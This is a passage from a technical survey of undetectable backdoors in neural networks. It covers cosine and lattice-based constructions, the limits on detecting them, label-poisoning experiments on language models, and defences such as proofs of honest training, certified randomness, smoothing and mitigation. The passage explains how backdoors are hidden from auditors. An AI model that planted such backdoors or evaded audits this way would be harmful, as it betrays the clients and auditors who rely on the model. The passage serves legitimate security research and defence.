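This weakens Goldwasser and colleagues' comparison between their backdoor's d^ε and the √d of natural adversarial examples. The cosine network is much more fragile than the √d limit requires. The key is small compared with √d but large compared with the distance over which the network's answers change.

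The key still has some practical value for a customer who cannot experiment with the bank's model, because it works on every input without any queries. But this advantage disappears once the outsider has a copy of the model, so it is much weaker than the one power asymmetry requires.

The objection also weakens the argument against robustness certificates when the certifier can read the weights. Honest cosine networks have many adversarial examples no farther from the original input than the change made by the backdoor key, so a sound certifier can refuse to certify both honest and backdoored networks without having to tell them apart.

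### Vaikuntanathan's revised account

Vaikuntanathan appears to accept the objection. In a footnote on his TCC slides, he thanks Christ and Gunn for highlighting the open problem of white-box undetectable backdoors for classification models. The 2022 proof that nobody can efficiently distinguish the two kinds of network still stands. It is not yet known whether any such construction can also give the key holder a power over labels that outsiders lack.

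In his April 2026 MIT lecture, Vaikuntanathan presented the cosine construction with a different goal. In the notes, which he wrote with colleagues, the trainer draws the weights so that their inner products with a secret vector s are close to whole numbers. Adding s to an input shifts every phase by nearly a whole number of cycles, so every cosine stays almost the same. Vaikuntanathan and his colleagues call this a semantic collision, in which two inputs that may be far apart have nearly identical features. They still describe the backdoor as white-box undetectable and do not discuss Christ and Gunn's objection.

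The new goal seems to avoid it. An outsider can flip a label by changing the sign of one sum, which doesn't require reversing every cosine. But to make two distant inputs collide, she has to find a shift that leaves every cosine unchanged. A wide enough honest layer almost certainly has no such shift of moderate length, so finding one would reveal the backdoor, and the hardness of CLWE rules that out.

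This works only if "collision" refers to the features. Distant inputs often share a label, as two very different approved applicants do. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, the notes from a lecture Vafa gave two days later in the same course, nevertheless define a backdoor in a two-label classifier as the ability to find a distant input with the same label. Taken literally, that definition gives the key holder no special power. In their conclusion, they are more careful about scope, writing that the course had shown how to plant white-box backdoors in "a limited class of models".

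### Collisions in deep networks

The July 2026 theorem of Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proves power asymmetry for collisions, and it covers networks with many layers. The networks must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n input coordinates by a matrix of standard normal numbers to produce m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training leaves this matrix unchanged.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by bounded factors.
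- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The trainer picks a secret vector z whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and draws the matrix A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x, the first layer gives nearly the same result for x and x + z. The later layers cannot amplify this small difference much, so the final outputs are close too.

The limit on shrinking is needed to rule out attacks by outsiders. Since the later layers cannot bring distant points together, anyone who finds two inputs with nearly equal outputs has also found a near-collision in the first layer. Vaikuntanathan and the same three researchers studied the problem of finding such near-collisions in their work on embeddings. They needed a new assumption there, but for collisions as close as those the theorem concerns, the problem's difficulty follows from the standard assumption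 about worst-case lattice problems.

The backdoor is statistically undetectable. Even with unlimited time, the largest advantage any tester can have in telling honest models from backdoored ones is the total variation distance between them, which is about √(m/n). The backdoor's strength is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 1,000, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the tester's advantage is at most about 3% and the strength is around 10²⁹⁶/β.

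A 3% advantage is small, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa show that a tester can come close to the limit with a simple test, adding up the squares of the first-layer weights, because this total tends to be slightly too low in a backdoored model. The construction therefore falls short of the 2022 definition in one respect, although it holds against testers with unlimited time, which that definition does not cover.

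They tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a network that turns each picture into an embedding. The first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow useful learning. In their illustration, a picture of a boot and its backdoored version had embeddings much closer together than those of two different boots. But √(m/n) is about 0.57 for this network, so the theorem gives almost no information about whether a tester could detect the backdoor.

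In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, they planted much stronger backdoors. The secret vector produced an output hundreds of millions of times shorter than the shortest that three other algorithms found. Their statistical proof doesn't cover backdoors this strong. They think efficient testers would still fail to detect them, but they don't prove it.

The theorem does not answer Vaikuntanathan's question about classifiers, because it produces collisions between distant inputs instead of flipped labels. The bi-Lipschitz constraint also excludes most ordinary classifiers, which reduce a large internal representation to a few outputs. The trainer cannot make any two chosen pictures collide, since the partner of x is always x plus the secret pattern z or a multiple of it. The trainer can also use z for a benign purpose, to prove who trained the model. Once the trainer reveals z,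 anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros.

### Other approaches

The obfuscation-based backdoors that Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues published in 2024 are also meant to stay hidden from someone who inspects the weights. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out that indistinguishability obfuscation, which these backdoors rely on, is still far from practical, and that even the honest models in the 2024 work have to contain obfuscated circuits.

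Two papers from May 2026 extend this research to trained deep image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, and a paper by Marte Eggen and colleagues give computational or experimental evidence that the backdoors are undetectable, instead of a statistical guarantee.

### The lattice results of November 2026

The July theorem, like the cosine backdoor, rests on a lattice assumption that Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices leaves intact. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that the attack applies to certain problems on module lattices, a type of structured lattice. For some of these problems, the attack's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Anthropic reported no improved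 attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG says other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical basis for those systems.

An efficient quantum algorithm for unstructured lattices would remove the evidence that CLWE is hard, and with it the proof that nobody can detect the cosine backdoor.

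## Verifying the training and removing backdoors without finding them

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", so anyone who uses an untrusted party's classifier has to accept the risk. Their theorems support this conclusion only under three conditions:

- The auditor is efficient.
- She examines the finished model and has no control over how the provider trained it.
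- Somebody has proved that an undetectable backdoor exists for that training method and for the access she has.

Dropping the efficiency condition would be almost no help to a real auditor, because nobody has unlimited computing power. Even unlimited power would barely help her detect backdoors in the embedding networks described in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

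The condition about the training method matters more, because the white-box proofs cover only certain kinds of network. In other kinds, an auditor who reads the weights may find a backdoor, but this isn't guaranteed.

An auditor gains most if she can influence or check the training itself. A client can also try to disable any backdoor without trying to detect it.

### Proving that the training was honest

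A client who needs only computing power can specify the algorithm and the data, then require a proof that the provider used them. The usual tool is a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was carried out as specified. The client can check the proof without repeating the computation, and the proof reveals nothing about the provider's secret inputs.

Such a proof rules out the signature backdoor, because the agreed algorithm would not have added a signature-checking circuit. It does not rule out the cosine backdoor, which needs only tampered random numbers that no efficient test can tell from honest ones. The client therefore has to know where the numbers came from, and Goldwasser and colleagues listed three ways to make sure of this:

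- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The provider proves that it sampled them properly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them by flipping coins jointly.

In joint coin-flipping, each server commits to a random string and reveals it only after all the others have committed. The servers then combine the strings bit by bit, writing 1 wherever an odd number of the strings have a 1. One honest server is enough to make the result random, and the commitments stop the last server from controlling the result by choosing its string after seeing the others.

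*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a similar use of public randomness beacons. The US standards agency NIST runs one that releases 512 random bits every minute. Users can combine its output with other sources so that the result is random as long as one source is. A few hundred bits can seed all the initial weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes calculating the seed from the dataset, which also fixes the order of the training examples.

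With certified randomness, Snoogle would get a working backdoor only by luck. Suppose the backdoor needs the inner product of the key with each of 100 weight vectors to be within 0.05 of a half-integer. For a key fixed in advance, randomly drawn weights meet this condition with probability 0.1¹⁰⁰, so even a trillion attempts would almost certainly fail.

Certified randomness also stops the July 2026 backdoor, which differs from honest training only in the first layer's random numbers. Honestly trained networks of this kind still contain colliding inputs, but nobody has a key to them and no efficient algorithm can find them.

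### What the proof costs and what it leaves out

Producing a proof of training takes considerably more work than the training itself. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is much harder than proving that a model gave a particular answer, because training is long, often randomised and orders of magnitude more complex. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every update step. It calls fine-tuning a small adapter the natural starting point because the large base model stays fixed, but a proof about the adapter does not show that the base model was free of backdoors. In the slides for the April 2026 lecture that Alam and Saalmann recorded, Vafa wrote that there is "still a long way to go" before such proofs are practical for large models.

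Proofs that require less computation certify the result of training instead of the steps. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a provider can prove that its language model reaches a claimed score on a public set of texts. This catches false claims about performance, but a model with an undetectable backdoor would get the same score as an honestly trained one on any texts an efficient auditor could choose.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered lack of expertise a more serious problem than cost. A bank that hires Snoogle because it doesn't know how to train a classifier cannot specify the algorithm. If Snoogle designs the network, it can build in a signature check and then truthfully prove that it followed the design.

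The same problem arises if Snoogle chooses the data. Cryptography can force a party to follow a protocol, but Alam and Saalmann point out that it cannot stop that party from supplying false inputs. A valid proof of training therefore does not rule out data poisoning.

### Backdoors planted through labels

Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that one kind of poisoning cannot have cryptographic protection. In this kind, the attacker's secret rule decides which inputs are triggers and affects the training only through the labels. The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker will use the backdoor, and the architecture and training randomness do not depend on the rule.

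Training installs the rule only if the resulting model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs. Anyone can then classify an input by checking whether the model misbehaves on it, so the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule just as well. No efficient attacker can install a rule this way if it is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

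The argument assumes that the defender holds labelled triggers. A bank would need a collection of profiles that it knew had been cleaned, and it is unlikely to have one before an attack. Kaneko suggests getting triggers from investigations after an attack, or from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The result also does not cover attackers who craft the training inputs themselves to fit a secret key.

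Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on equal numbers of examples. The table gives averages over the four models when the attacker's data contained 10,000 triggers. Accuracy counts triggers and other inputs equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| Trigger rule | How accurately the attacker's model follows the rule | How accurately the defender recovers it |
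|---|---|---|
| One number in a secret position is large | 90% | 89% |
| A sum with secret weights has a large remainder | about 50% | about 50% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The attacker never gained much advantage. For the rule with secret weights, the models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Each input for this rule was a list of only 16 numbers, too short for real cryptographic security. The experiment therefore shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails on such a rule, and other methods might succeed.

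In another experiment, Kaneko's defender started without any labelled triggers. The backdoor activated only when all of its secret strings appeared together. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by observing how the backdoored model responded. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

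### Averaging over nearby inputs

A client who cannot check the training can still smooth the model's answers, a method Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022. She makes several copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on them and averages the answers. Two inputs that are close enough together then get nearly the same answer, however maliciously Snoogle built the model. The answers stay accurate only if the true labels also vary smoothly.

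For a classifier with two labels, Alam and Saalmann state the guarantee more exactly. The noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the smoothed answer is the label that the model gives most often on noisy copies. If the model gives this label with probability p, no change to the input shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9, R is about 1.28σ.

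The client therefore needs to know roughly how large the attacker's change can be, because the trigger still works if she adds too little noise, and the model's ordinary answers become useless if she adds too much. A cosine backdoor with a key of length 20 would require σ to be about 16 at p = 0.9, but in that network a random change of total length 1 already makes the label nearly random. An attacker who knows σ can also plan for it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let a signature-based trigger keep working despite some noise.

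Goldwasser, Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) were more critical of smoothing in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which appeared at the 2025 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). They wrote that smoothing "is not an effective defense against malicious backdoors", because it relies on the model being right about most inputs near the one of interest. A malicious trainer can make the model wrong about the whole neighbourhood, which is such a tiny part of the data that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

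They use "backdoor" more broadly than the 2022 definition, to cover any malicious choice among equally accurate models. In their example, a tax authority buys a fraud detector from a company called Eve. Eve might charge tax evaders to learn a small change that gets a return approved, such as writing an address slightly differently. Smoothing could block this if the change is small enough. But Eve might instead keep a blacklist of people whose returns the model always flags. Smoothing cannot protect these people if the model also flags every similar return.

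### Correcting a faulty program

The STOC paper instead proposes querying the model at random inputs, which may be far from the input of interest, and combining the answers. This approach, called mitigation, disables any backdoor without detecting it first. Zamir compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The technique is called random self-reduction and dates from the 1980s. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain it with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and calculates

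P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) ).

To add 595 and 1,431 with u = 212, for example, the user asks the program for 595 + 212 = 807, then 1,431 − 212 = 1,219, and finally 807 + 1,219 = 2,026. A wrong answer to 595 + 1,431 does no harm, because the user never asks for that sum.

One run of this procedure is less reliable than the original program. It makes three calls, which are all correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so the run may fail up to 39% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer reduces the error. If the runs are independent and each fails 39% of the time, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time after 11 runs, 1% after 101 and 0.003% after 301.

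The example depends on the faults being scattered at random. A deliberate attacker could corrupt every sum that includes 595, which would spoil every run while affecting few inputs overall. The method can withstand such an attacker only if each query looks like a random input by itself, even though the queries together determine the answer.

### Querying along a random line

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieved this for models that predict a number when the true values are close to a linear function of n input coordinates. Their method assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded region without dents or holes. For an input of interest x*, it works as follows:

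1. Pick two random points x and x′ on a straight line from x*, in such a way that each point by itself is uniformly distributed over the region.
2. Ask the model for its predictions f(x) and f(x′).
3. Extend the line through these two values back to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

If x and x′ are at distances t and t′ from x*, the estimate is

(t′·f(x) − t·f(x′)) / (t′ − t).

For example, predictions of 5.4 at distance 0.8 and 5.7 at distance 0.9 imply a value of 3.0 at x*. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers at x* and everywhere near it, but the method almost never uses those answers.

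The points on the line must be chosen mostly close to the ball's surface, with probability rⁿ of falling within a fraction r of the radius, where n is the dimension. A point chosen uniformly along a radius would fall within half the radius of the centre, x*, half the time. In a 100-dimensional ball, that region holds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so the attacker could corrupt all of it without affecting the model's measured accuracy.

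This makes the estimate sensitive to small errors, because the two points are usually much closer to each other than to x*. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the prediction of 5.4 changes the estimate by 0.09. In general, errors grow by a factor proportional to n, and an attacker can steer the estimate within that margin. If the noise in the true values is benign, a refined version that uses some trusted labelled data reduces the growth to about n^0.9 and removes any systematic bias.

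The basic method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries it makes does not depend on n. Fitting a new linear model would take a number of examples proportional to n. The method also extends to polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line, but errors grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ. With 100 coordinates and degree 3, that factor is roughly 700 million before constant factors, so the supplied model would have to be almost perfect on most inputs.

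### Local and global mitigation

The line method is local, meaning it corrects the answer to one input at a time, whereas a global mitigator produces an entire clean model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues built a global mitigator for functions of n variables, each +1 or −1, assuming that all combinations of values are equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each the product of some subset of the variables. Their method requires the true labels to be close to a function whose nonzero weights all have size at least τ.

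The mitigator uses the suspect model only to find which parities have large weights. It then estimates the weights from trusted data and builds a new function. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so an attacker has almost no influence over the result.

The security guarantee expresses this idea in general. For each data distribution, the defender specifies a canonical distribution of clean models, which does not depend on what the attacker supplies. Whenever the supplied model's error is at most ε₀, a secure mitigator must do two things, except with negligible probability:

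- Its output has error at most ε₁.
- Its output is essentially the same as a model from the canonical distribution.

For the global method, "essentially the same" means that even an observer with unlimited time has only a negligible chance of telling the two apart. For the local methods, it means the answer to every input is within a fixed margin of the canonical answer. Alam and Saalmann describe the guarantee in terms of a simulator, an algorithm that gives almost the same answers as the mitigator without ever seeing the supplied model. Anything the attacker hid in that model can therefore have little effect on the mitigator's answers.

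The global method can take much less computation than retraining. For functions with the complexity of a decision tree of depth about log₂ n, it runs in polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples. But with 1,000 input variables, the theorem requires the supplied model to be wrong on at most about one input in 36 million, and checking this would take tens of millions of labelled examples.

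### The need for structure

The client can test everything the guarantees assume about the supplied model by measuring its accuracy on trusted data. But the guarantees also assume that the bank's true labels are close to a function of the required kind, and the method may fail if they are not. The proofs further require uniformly distributed inputs, and real loan applications are not uniformly distributed.

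Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. A client with enough trusted data can always discard the model and train a new one, so mitigation is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources. If Snoogle is honest and supplies a perfect model, mitigation amounts to learning the true labels with the help of queries. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that queries give essentially no advantage to a learning algorithm that must work for every distribution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues conclude that no method limited to queries can work for every distribution and still be more efficient than retraining.

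In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) also found that defence depends on structure, but they studied a different game. The attacker chooses a data distribution and a function, receives a random trigger, and changes the function at that trigger while leaving it almost the same elsewhere. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. She can read the whole function but has no trusted labels. In the STOC paper, the data distribution comes from nature, and the attacker chooses which input to target.

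If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, the defender can win Christiano and colleagues' game efficiently. She learns from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, predicts its output on the given input and checks whether the prediction matches the actual output. For small decision trees and uniformly distributed inputs, she can win even faster than she could by learning the function. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and certain other cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. This result holds even though the defender can read the function, a case that the STOC paper's lower bounds do not cover.

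At TCC in 2025, Vaikuntanathan asked whether a client can remove a backdoor without detecting it, and answered "(Maybe) YES!". He suggested that language models might have a structure suited to random self-reduction. A model's predictions can be arranged in a table with a row for every opening text and a column for every continuation, where each entry is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that continuation after that opening. Ankur Moitra, Allen Liu, Noah Golowich and Abhishek Shetty recently showed that such tables are close to low-rank, so a fairly small set of rows can approximate the others. In Vaikuntanathan's example, a weighted sum of the rows for three nonsensical phrases, one of them "wearing gathered eyes hide bone", approximates the row for the start of a story about a boy who loved frogs.

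A client might therefore work out a model's response to a sensitive prompt from its responses to unrelated ones. Vaikuntanathan raised this as a question and gave no algorithm. The line method works because each query looks like a typical input, for which the client has evidence that the model is accurate. Nonsensical phrases are not typical inputs, and the client would also need a way to find the weights that an attacker could not manipulate. In the April 2026 lecture, Vafa listed as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful sense.
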